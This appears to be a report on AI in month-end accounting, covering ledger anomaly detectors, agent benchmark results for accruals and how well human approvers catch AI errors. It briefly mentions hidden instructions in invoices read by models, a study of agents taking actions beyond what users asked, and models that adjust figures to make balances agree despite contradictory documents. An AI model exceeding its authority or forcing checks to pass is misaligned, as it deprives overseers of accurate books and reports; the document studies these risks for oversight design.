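False delivery accruals are probably a problem of this kind. A model that processes entries one by one has no access to the invoice that arrives a month later. If the same false accrual recurs every month, it also becomes part of the pattern the model learns to reconstruct. Forecasting an account's monthly total could reveal a sudden drop in cost, but a forecast based on a year of false figures would also be wrong.

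### Language models that read the description

A language model can use the words in an entry, such as "Correction per CFO, no invoice", as well as its codes and numbers. A model given only accounts and amounts would miss that information. The language model takes the entry as text and returns a verdict with an explanation.

In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on 5,000 entries from the artificial garden-tools ledger, 50 of them anomalous. The small open model Mistral 8B found 48 of the 50 and raised 12 false flags. The rules found all 50 but raised 942 false flags, and an Isolation Forest found all 50 but raised 169. Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-5-mini, for example, found all 50 but raised 466 false flags. Mistral's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 80 percent. The published 90 percent is an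 average that also counts how well it recognised normal entries.

The same researchers tested models on 5,000 real transactions from a business partner. Gemma-7B performed best, catching 256 of 329 labelled anomalies with 32 false flags. But nobody had confirmed that those anomalies were errors or fraud. The labels came from the kind of rules that the language model was supposed to improve on, so the test measured how well its output matched those rules. Gemma's instructions also included the Isolation Forest's result for each transaction. Without those results, its false flags rose from 32 to 1,973.

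Kadir and colleagues supplied the memo text but not the attached documents. A model that can open attachments could compare the supplier, date and amount on an invoice with those in the entry, and detect when a March invoice is used to support a June cost. At Macy's the employee had falsified the documents, so this comparison might have found nothing wrong. Reading free text also exposes the model to hidden instructions, as does reading invoices to draft an accrual.

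Language models are better at detecting that a financial statement contains an error than at locating it. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in real financial statements and gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, transaction data to check them against. Both models recognised every statement that contained a single error. GPT-4 identified the right line 74 percent of the time, but completed every step from detection to a corrected statement in only 4 percent of cases. Real fraud is harder to identify than planted errors. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which uses company filings and US enforcement cases, found that current models struggled to combine the figures with management's account of them, and that larger models were not consistently better.

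### Why most flags are false

Bad entries are so rare in a real ledger that even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags. If a company had 200,000 manual entries, of which 20 were bad, a detector with 90 percent recall would flag 18 of the bad ones. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, it would also flag about 4,000 good entries.

precision = 18 ÷ (18 + 4,000) = 0.45 percent

A reviewer would find one bad entry for every 223 flags. Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each would take 670 hours, or about four months of one person's working time. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.009 percent for half the flags to be right.

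Results look far better in published tests because researchers plant many more anomalies. About 1 entry in 100 was bad in both tests on the garden-tools ledger, compared with 1 in 10,000 at the illustrative company. The last column below is calculated by applying each system's recall and false alarm rate to that company.

| System | Planted anomalies found | False flags | Precision in the test | Precision with 20 bad in 200,000 |
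|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 573 of 573 | 10,019 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Entries flagged by both the rules and the Isolation Forest | 554 of 573 | 1,214 | 31% | 0.4% |
| Isolation Forest with the rules' results as input | 573 of 573 | 1,881 | 23% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 of 50 | 12 | 80% | 4% |

Mistral's result would still be useful, since reviewing about 500 flags would take 84 hours and 19 of them would be correct. But the test used 50 planted anomalies in an artificial ledger, and a real ledger probably contains more unusual but legitimate entries. A buyer should ask a vendor for the false alarm rate and the share of bad entries in the test, because precision alone doesn't show how the system would perform on another ledger.

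### Ranking and grouping

Few teams will read all 4,018 flags. Suppose the illustrative company can spare 50 hours, enough to review 300 entries. If the flags are in random order, the reviewer should expect to find one bad entry, perhaps two, at an average of about 37 hours each. If the detector's scores put 12 of the 18 bad entries in the first 300, the reviewer finds those 12 at about four hours each but doesn't reach the other six.

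The order of review need not depend on score alone. A $2 million entry with a middling score may deserve attention before a $200 entry with a high one. A company can also reserve places on the review list for each kind of risk. Gronewald and colleagues proposed a measure that divides the review budget equally among anomaly types and gives no credit beyond a type's share. With 100 reviews and five types, only the first 20 hits of each type count. The nearest-neighbour detector, with 34 hits, did better on this measure than the three detectors that had 98. They used the measure to compare detectors, but a team could fill its review list similarly by taking the top entries from each of several tests.

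Grouping flags saves time because false flags tend to have common causes. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues found that the rules also matched 1,571 of the 1,881 false flags in the garden-tools study. Purchases and sales of a single item accounted for 284 of the remaining 310, and a reviewer who noticed this could deal with all 284 together. If 3,000 of the 4,018 flags at the illustrative company come from 60 recurring entries, spending half an hour on each group takes 30 hours. The other 1,018 flags take 170 hours, so the total falls from 670 hours to 200.

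A reviewer may read one entry and wrongly clear the whole group. For example, three years of false delivery accruals would be grouped together, and any one of them might look fine. But the group is also the best place to catch them if it shows each month's accrual beside the invoice that followed, because accruals that are below the invoice month after month are much more suspicious than one low estimate.

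Companies may want to retrain the detector on its reviewers' decisions. In a simulation by Gronewald and colleagues, a model started with the first 25 entries on its list and retrained after each batch of 25. After 100 reviews it had found 68 anomalies on average, against 40 for a list that never changed. But it found only 3 of the 8 types of anomaly, barely more than the 2.7 found without retraining. The reviewers had confirmed the types already at the top of the list, and the model found more anomalies of those types. For the model to learn about the other types, reviewers also need to check some entries from further down the list.

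### What authority a flag carries

A flag is a proposal that a person look at an entry. The system that raises it should not post, reverse or clear anything. If the entry is already in the ledger, it stays there while a reviewer checks the supporting documents. The reviewer then either closes the flag with a written reason or asks for a correction, which is a new journal entry and needs its own approval. A company can also have its ledger software hold flagged entries until a person decides whether to post them.

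The flag should give a reason that the reviewer can check, such as "First posting to this account in 14 months, by a user who has never used it." A score of 0.97 alone doesn't show the reviewer where to start. Reviewers should be more cautious with a language model's explanation, because Kadir and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model produced its result.

Flags are useful only if someone acts on them. *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (Auditor Liability Bulletin, 2025) lists common failings that PCAOB staff found in audits. Some auditors had tested none of the entries that met their own fraud criteria. Others had not checked that the set of entries was complete, and a detector can't flag an entry that is missing from its file. The company's reviewers should compare the number and total value of the entries in the file with the ledger before they rely on the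 flags. External auditors have a separate duty to follow up on what they find in their own analysis of the full ledger.

### Entries that nobody flagged

If people read only flagged entries, leaving an entry unflagged has the same effect as approving it. At the illustrative company, the detector leaves 195,982 entries unflagged, including two bad ones. No one reviews them individually, so whoever sets the threshold has in effect approved them as a class. Raising the threshold from the top 2 percent to the top 1 percent saves time by removing about 2,000 more entries from human review, so someone other than the person whose workload it reduces must approve the change.

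The same thing happens when a second model filters the first one's flags. In the garden-tools study, keeping only the entries that the Isolation Forest also flagged cut the list produced by the rules from 10,592 entries to 1,768. The reviewer had 8,824 fewer entries to check, but 19 of the dropped entries were planted anomalies. Gronewald and colleagues advise checking the dropped entries too, since they may include large errors.

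So reviewers have to sample what the system did not flag. If they read a random 300 of the 195,982 unflagged entries, they have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding either of the two bad ones. If all 300 are fine, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged entries are bad, but 1 percent is almost 2,000 entries. Reviewers can use a random sample to discover that the detector is missing a common problem, but they will almost never find an isolated fraud this way.

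Some of the reading time is better spent on entries where an error would matter most. Reviewers can read every unflagged entry above a set amount, then take separate samples from accruals, from each subsidiary and from the entries of anyone who both prepares an estimate and keeps its documents. Tired reviewers miss problems in these samples as they do in flagged entries, so the samples should be small enough to read properly.

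A company can also test the detector by planting anomalies in a copy of the ledger. It might add 20 accruals that are too low, 20 postings to new accounts and 20 payments matched to the wrong invoice, then count how many of each the detector flags. If it flags all the postings to new accounts but none of the low accruals, a person needs to check the accruals by other means. For delivery costs, someone other than the preparer could get statements directly from the carriers and compare them with the amount owed in the ledger.

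## How often AI gets accruals and ledger work right

In late November 2026, the best AI agent on APEX-Accounting, a test of month-end accounting, met 71.5 percent of the grading criteria, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The top score was 56.4 percent in July 2026, when Mercor, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released the test with Ramp, a finance software company. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, which now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and gives no credit for hedged answers.

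A late-September list in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is probably easier to compare with the July scores, because Claude Fable 5's score was still 56.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 61.8 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 61.0 and GPT-6 Astra with 57.9.

None of these percentages is the share of tasks done correctly. An agent can meet most of a task's criteria and still get the entry wrong. Mercor says even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Only the July results were published in enough detail to show why.

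### What the agents had to do

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on ten fictional companies built by 42 accounting experts. Each company is at a month-end close and has a ledger, spreadsheets, PDFs and other records. The agent receives a short request that names no method and usually no files. It must find the documents it needs, seven or eight on average, and write an answer. Another AI model grades the answer against about 14 pass-or-fail criteria set by the experts for each task. Its grades matched those of human graders 97 percent of the time.

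The nine models tested scored between 24.4 and 56.4 percent overall. The table shows the share of criteria met by the top three and by GLM-5.2, a cheaper model whose weights anyone can download.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% | 44.1% |
| Data entry | 26 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
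| Variance analysis | 28 | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 31.0% |
| All tasks | 160 | 56.4% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 42.7% |

Schedules and accruals were the hardest category for all nine models, tied with data entry for one of them. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps and amount of judgement involved.

In a sample task about a law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of the 24 criteria even though it missed a misclassified cost. The firm pays some costs on its clients' behalf and expects to recover them, so those costs belong in an asset account, but someone had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense. The model confirmed that the asset account and the supporting schedule both showed zero, corrected the labels on $2,950 of other items, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had found the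 attorneys' bills but never opened the addendum that made the fees recoverable, and it treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Passing once and passing every time

Each model attempted each task eight times. Benchek and colleagues counted an attempt as a pass only if it met every criterion. They reported pass@8, the share of tasks a model passed at least once, and pass^8, the share it passed all eight times.

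| Model | Single attempt | At least once in eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |

No model passed more than 2.6 percent of the 160 tasks, or about four, on every attempt. For 93 of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

Suppose every task were equally hard for Claude Fable 5 and each attempt were an independent draw with a 9.5 percent chance of success. The two rates would then be:

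at least once in eight = 1 − (1 − 0.095)⁸ = 55 percent

all eight = 0.095⁸, or practically zero

The real figures are 20.1 and 1.9 percent, so the tasks clearly differ. The model failed about four-fifths of them every time and passed the rest roughly half the time. Running it again would help only with the tasks it sometimes passes.

An AI system that gets a task right once in eight attempts is useful when a quick test can identify the right answer. A programmer can run eight versions of some code and keep the one that works. Accruals have no such test, because ledger software accepts any entry with equal debits and credits. If eight runs produce three different amounts, an accountant still has to work out which is right. Even if all eight produce the same amount, they may share the same mistake.

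A company also books the same accruals every month. An agent that got each accrual right 95 percent of the time, far better than any score above, would still get about ten wrong in a month with 200 accruals. If its errors were independent, it would have only a 54 percent chance of getting a given recurring accrual right in all twelve months of a year (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

Consistency is improving, at least in other professional work. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3 percent of the tasks in all four attempts. Passing four times in a row is easier than passing eight times, and the researchers had revised the tasks so that the files always contained a single correct answer.

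The revised grading also stopped rewarding scattergunning, in which a model lists several answers to a question that has only one. The old grading gave credit if any of them was right. An accrual of $78,000 to $120,000 for a half-finished consulting project isn't scattergunning, because the documents leave the amount open. It would be if the contract fixed the amount and the agent had failed to read it.

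### The right documents and the wrong basis

Benchek and colleagues took 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models and had an AI model sort them by cause of failure. About seven in ten failed because of reasoning errors, fewer than a quarter because the model didn't find information or follow instructions, and none because it misused a tool. In most cases, the model had the right documents but applied the wrong rule, source or calculation to them.

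In one task, an organisation held $15,000 in donor-restricted funds, which it could release only with the donor's written authorisation. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as that authorisation and released the balance. This kind of error is hard to catch because the draft entry balances, the amount is right, and the cited document exists. The approver has to notice that the document came from the programme director, who may well want to spend the money, and not from the donor.

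GPT-5.6 Sol made a different kind of error in a task about hotel rooms. It subtracted out-of-order rooms from the number of room-nights, which should have stayed fixed. If a company spread $90,000 over 2,850 room-nights instead of 3,000, the rate would be $31.58 instead of $30, and the wrong rate would look just as plausible.

In seven of the 74 attempts, the model worked out a correct figure and later dropped or contradicted it. A company can catch some of these errors by having ordinary software compare the amount in the draft entry with the amount in the agent's calculation.

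A second AI model may not catch the first one's errors. On a task about moving finished products out of work in progress, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same wrong cost variance, taken from the same source. If one had reviewed the other's entry, it might have repeated the error and approved the entry.

The software around the model made little difference. A version modelled on Ramp's own agent design raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Spending limits mattered more for some models. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 percent of criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2 percent with a limit of $50, at an average cost of about $32. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of the higher score for about $5. A company buying an accounting agent should therefore ask which model it runs on and what spending limit the vendor sets, since a good published score may come from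 a much more expensive setup than the one on sale.

### Easier tasks, and people on the same tasks

APEX-Accounting underestimates how well agents do on ordinary work, because Mercor selected its tasks for difficulty. Experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, and models did well on that full set. Mercor then kept the ten companies whose hardest tasks three leading models did worst on.

It also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for more information. No remaining task allows a clarifying question. For the consulting project, a good accountant would ask about the missing week of timesheets before proposing an amount, but the test can't show whether an agent would ask or guess.

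On routine entries, even a weaker model can do very well. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, gave GLM 5.2 a real quarter of a small UK company's books, with 59 transactions to enter. The resulting return for VAT, the UK sales tax, came within 7 pence of the one people had prepared. The same model met 31 percent of the criteria on schedules and accruals. The VAT return required little judgement, because people had already found the invoices and written notes on anything unclear. A close total is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

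People also do badly on APEX-style tasks. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience attempted four simplified versions without AI. They scored about 37 percent on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

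The test format partly explains how the accountants scored. The original tasks contained realistic traps meant to defeat AI models, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants couldn't ask colleagues and didn't know the company. The task writers had expected about 30 percent from a junior accountant and 55 percent from a mid-level one. Still, a low AI score on the full test doesn't show that a person would have done better.

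Claude Opus 5 met only 54.5 percent of the criteria on the full test but was perfect on the simplified tasks. A company might therefore gain more from narrowing and defining an agent's task than from waiting for a better model. For example, the company's policy could state which measure of progress to use for fixed-fee projects.

### Entries that balance but cite the wrong document

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) grades the books a model produces, whereas APEX-Accounting grades a written answer. The model receives a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for a fictional business. It has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce the closing balance sheet. Of the 710 bundles, 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. In those cases, the model should flag the problem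 and not produce a balance sheet.

The researchers tested six models, all older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The best, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46 percent of the bundles that contained no contradictions. Accuracy fell sharply on harder bundles. Gemini 3 Flash got about nine in ten right on the simplest bundles and almost none on the hardest, which combined subjects such as leases, foreign currency and deferred tax.

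Many of the wrong balance sheets came from addition errors. When DeepSeek Chat added up its own entries, only 7 percent of its balance sheets were correct. When Tumpati and colleagues ran the model's entries through a ledger program that always computes the same totals from the same entries, 47 percent were correct. Companies use ledger software for this addition, so these errors matter less there than they do in the 7 percent score.

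Wrong citations are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on an evidence pack. In a smaller sample, 52 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger citation instructions lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing irrelevant documents from the bundle lowered it by 26 points. Accountants will probably get better citations by giving the agent only the relevant documents than by writing a stricter prompt.

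The researchers also tried using the ledger to help the models correct themselves. If a model reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300, the program returned the difference of $2,800 and allowed one revision. It did not identify which entry was wrong. For the three models tested, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correctly identifying them fell by 52 points and Qwen 3's by 17. Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 13, which may have been chance. When a model missed a contradiction on its first try, the program sent back balance differences, and the model then tried to make the numbers agree instead of questioning the documents.

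Companies use similar feedback whenever they let an agent retry until its reconciliation balances. It is safer to have the agent check the documents for contradictions first and let only a person clear any it finds. Otherwise the agent may remove the best sign that something is wrong.

### Searching a full folder

A company's files contain far more than an agent needs for any one accrual. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured how the extra documents affect models' answers. Six leading models answered 41 questions about a fictional set of finance and insurance files, three times each, under two conditions: with only the documents that contained the answer, and with the whole folder. The questions came from due diligence, the checking investors do before a deal, but an agent preparing an accrual faces a similar search.

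All six models were less accurate with the full folder. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell the least, from 83 to 79 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell the most, from 85 to 67.5 percent. Each correct answer cost between 1.6 and 7 times as much. With the full folder, every model still scored above 90 percent on questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but accuracy ranged from 38 to 71 percent on those designed to need five. The consulting accrual needs at least four look-ups: the contract, the invoices, the timesheets and the manager's estimate.

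The models were often confident when they were wrong. They had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and 72 percent of the wrong answers in the full folder were rated 80 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers above 90. Those ratings averaged about 98, but roughly 82 percent of those answers were right.

Sánchez later found that the grading program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, for example a date written in another style, so true accuracy was probably somewhat higher. In a provisional regrading, about half of the wrong answers had ratings of 80 or more. That is still far too many for a company to let an agent post every answer it rates above a threshold. A threshold is useful only if the company has checked how often answers above it are right.

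### Errors that carry over to the next month

Errors in a real ledger carry forward, because one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. APEX-Accounting and FinBalance both test a single period, so neither can show how these errors affect the ledger over a year.

*The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, in Public Accountant, describes AccountingBench, a test released in July 2025 by Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York. Models had to close the books of a real business using one year of its records, and their errors compounded from month to month. Those models are now well over a year old. Current ones make fewer mistakes, but each mistake can still spread in the same way.

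Suppose an AI agent records a $4,000 monthly repair contract as equipment in January, then copies that treatment for each later invoice. By December, $48,000 is in the wrong account. Comparing each month with the previous one would not reveal the error, because the entries match. Someone has to check the treatment against the contract itself from time to time.

### Drafting and unsupervised posting

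An AI draft can be worth having even if it is usually imperfect. If p is the chance that the draft is right, the average time per accrual is:

time with AI = time to check + (1 − p) × time to repair

Suppose an accountant needs 60 minutes to prepare a difficult accrual alone, 20 minutes to check an AI draft and 30 minutes to repair a bad one. If only one draft in ten is fully right, checking and repair take an average of 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47 minutes, which saves 13 minutes per accrual. If half are right, the average falls to 35 minutes.

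If repairing a wrong draft means starting again, which takes 60 minutes, and one draft in ten is right, the task takes 74 minutes on average, longer than it would without AI. A wrong basis is the most common type of failure in APEX-Accounting and the most likely to force a fresh start. An agent should therefore state the basis and the authorisation at the top of its draft, so that the accountant can reject a bad draft in two minutes instead of twenty. These estimates assume that the accountant notices the error.

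If an agent posts without approval, its errors go straight into the books. Benchek and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet close the books unsupervised, and Mercor still said on its November page that they cannot do it reliably. For accruals that need judgement, the published scores are much too low for unsupervised posting. The results on simple, well-defined work do not rule it out for narrow classes of entry, but a company would first have to measure accuracy on its own entries.

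To be 95 percent confident that an AI agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 entries of a given kind wrong, a company needs to check about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. At 200 such entries a month, that takes 15 months of data. The company can use past months whose correct answers it already knows, as long as the agent cannot see those answers. It should run the agent on each month several times to measure consistency, and remove a contract or alter an invoice in some of the runs. The agent passes those altered runs only if it stops and asks.

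## What a person's approval catches and misses

The most useful measure of an approver who reads AI drafts is their catch rate, the share of wrong drafts they stop. Suppose an AI agent drafts 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and the approver catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. The approver stops 30, and the other 20 reach the books.

These figures are illustrative, but one study did find that people caught about 60 percent of an AI agent's unauthorized actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of messages, purchases and deletions. Those who reviewed actions one at a time stopped 142 of the 238 that went beyond what they had asked for.

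### Adding a second checker

Suppose the company adds a second AI model that catches 70 percent of wrong drafts. The benefit depends on which ones it catches. If its misses have nothing to do with the approver's, 6 errors remain:

50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6

But if the model catches everything the approver catches, 30 of its 35 catches are duplicates, and 15 errors remain.

| Of 50 wrong drafts | Caught by both | Approver only | Model only | Neither |
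|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 21 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Model catches all that the approver catches | 30 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

In the second row, the approver adds nothing as a detector, because the model alone would also have missed 15. A company should therefore ask how many of the approver's misses the second checker finds. Here, a model with the same 70 percent catch rate finds either 14 or 5 of the 20.

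When one AI system checks another's drafts, it also matters whether the two have similar weaknesses. The checker has to catch the errors that the drafting model made, and if it has similar weaknesses, it will catch a smaller share of them than of a general sample of errors. Benchek and colleagues describe the failures of the three best models on their accounting test as "strikingly similar". Models can fail in similar ways on different entries, but it would be optimistic to assume that their misses are independent.

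A checker that works from different information is more likely to find different errors. For example, a short script can recompute an accrual from the contract price, and a second model can read the source documents without seeing the first model's explanation.

The second model's verdict can also change how the approver behaves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when an AI prediction was confident. If a "no issues found" message lowers the approver's catch rate from 60 to 40 percent, 9 errors remain instead of 6, even if the model and the approver miss errors independently. It is safer to hide the verdict until the approver has decided. If management cites the verdict as evidence that the control works, COSO's test for reliance on AI also applies.

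### What approval rates hide

An approval rate means little unless the company knows how many of the requests were bad. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that figure alone doesn't show that they are rubber-stamping. The approver in the example above also approves 97 percent of drafts, rejecting 30 of 1,000. Someone who rejected 30 drafts at random would have the same rate but catch only one or two of the 50 errors.

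Anthropic ran a test with known bad requests in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and an automated classifier stopped 937 of them, according to Hyrax, a software vendor's blog. The testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used its figures to justify making automated review the default, and they cover programmers' commands rather than journal entries. Automated review did less well in Yan's experiment, where it stopped about 54 percent of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than people did. Still, a catch rate that falls as the session goes on is a bad sign for an accountant with 200 accruals to approve on the last evening of the close.

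A person's approval can miss problems partly because the prompt shows too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough to decide. A ledger prompt that reads "Approve journal 4471?" also gives the reviewer too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

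### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment closer to accounting. They asked 2,784 people, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented each figure on screen as the AI's, but had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves.

| Planted error | A similar error in an accrual | Caught |
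|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Two digits swapped in an invoice amount | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | An amount from the wrong month | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks a definition | A cost on the wrong basis | 31% |

Participants missed about two-thirds of the rule errors, even though the definitions containing the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

This is a problem for accruals because about seven in ten of the AI failures that Benchek and colleagues analysed were reasoning errors. Suppose 35 of the 50 wrong drafts apply the wrong rule, 10 take a figure from the wrong place and 5 have wrong digits. At these catch rates, the approver would stop about 23 of them, or 45 percent. A trained accountant should catch more of the accounting rule errors than the public would. But ordinary software can catch many of the wrong digits, so a larger share of the errors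 left for the approver would be hard to catch.

Expertise gives only limited protection against an AI system's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw an AI system's wrong label answered wrongly 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for members of the public. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece student work with a deliberately wrong score. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were 22 percent further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as coming from an AI system rather than another teacher.

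Review can be worthwhile even when people miss some errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court documents with an AI assistant's recommendations. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes and generally did better than either people or the assistant working alone, because they gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

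### Accountants and confidence scores

In a 2026 paper in the Journal of Accounting Research, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants in their ordinary work. They surveyed 277 accountants. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI software, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The software suggests a category for each transaction, with a confidence score.

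Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week than those who did not, and closed the month 7.5 days sooner. But they had chosen to use it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of accountant who adopts new software. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that Choi and Xie also ran a randomised pilot experiment in which accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. Their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), lists a planned sample of about 300 participants.

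Experienced accountants stepped in more often when the AI's confidence was low. According to the paper, as quoted by CFO Dive, less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low", or may underuse its suggestions. But accountants in general tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions, according to MIT Sloan. More experienced accountants also used AI slightly less for accruals and more for simple categorisation.

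Reviewing drafts with low confidence ratings is sensible, but it catches only the errors in those drafts. In Sánchez's test, at least half of the wrong answers had confidence ratings of 80 or above, so an approver who examined only drafts rated below 80 could catch at most about half of such errors.

### Auditors who discount AI evidence

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and give an AI system's evidence too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), an experiment from before generative AI was common in accounting, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's figure for a complex estimate. Some auditors received the evidence from their firm's AI system and others from a human specialist. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller adjustments, especially when management had built its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

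Suppose management sets aside $10 million for bad loans and the evidence points to $14 million. An auditor might propose adding $3 million if the evidence came from a human specialist, but only $2 million if it came from an AI. If the evidence is sound, the auditor's doubts about AI leave the amount set aside another $1 million too low.

Later experiments looked for what changes this behaviour. In 2024, Commerford and other researchers studied auditors who could give the AI system their own input. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) summarises the result: the effect depended on how strongly an auditor believed that outside forces control events. Gies College of Business (2025) reports another study, by Commerford and Jenny Ulla, in which how a firm described an algorithm's ability to adapt influenced how much people relied on it.

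Professional pride may also be involved. Gies College of Business (2026) describes an experiment in which some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest before working through a case with AI-supported advice. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers argue that experienced auditors may discount such advice to cope with feeling that their own expertise is becoming obsolete.

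Auditors discount AI, while people approving an agent's requests seem to trust it too much. One possible explanation is that both stay close to the figure they saw first. In the 2022 experiment, management's figure was already there when the AI contradicted it, whereas an approver usually starts from the AI's draft. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle whether this explanation is right. If it is, the same controller could trust AI drafts too much and be too quick to dismiss AI flags on entries that colleagues have already made.

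### Accepting a wrong draft and rejecting a sound one

Researchers call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the ideal as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

| | Accepting a wrong draft | Rejecting a sound draft |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the books | A misstatement enters | The entry is late, or a worse figure replaces it |
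| Chance that someone notices | Low, because the entry looks finished | Higher, because someone has to redo the work |
| Conditions that favour it | Many similar requests, a confident AI, extra work to make a correction, little experience, a favourable view of AI | AI evidence against an existing figure, too much confidence in one's own information, a threat to professional standing |

People outside auditing also under-rely on AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. The same fact-checkers worked less when the AI was confident, so one person can both under-rely and over-rely on AI. A human veto does not always do harm, however. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving a human adviser the final say at a large European savings bank did not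 lower the quality of the advice.

Telling approvers to be stricter mostly leads them to accept fewer wrong figures but reject more correct ones. In the emissions experiment, participants who disliked AI made this trade and were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted towards their results were wrong. In the example of 1,000 drafts, only 50 are wrong. When errors are that rare, approvers gain more from better information than from being more suspicious. If they reject an extra 5 percent of all drafts, wrong and sound alike, they catch two or three more wrong ones and send back about 48 more sound ones.

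### Review designs that may catch more

The simplest change is to have approvers write down a rough figure before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. Huang and colleagues build an accounting procedure on this idea. The accountant records an estimate, sees the AI's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and signs a written conclusion. They have not tested whether accountants decide better this way, and they warn that accountants can anchor on their own early mistakes.

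The estimate can be very rough. For the $365,000 maintenance contract, a controller who divides by 12 expects about $30,400 for February. The correct accrual is $28,000, but the estimate is close enough to show that a draft of $40,000 or −$3,000 is wrong. The controller should work from the contract rather than last month's entry, which may contain the same mistake.

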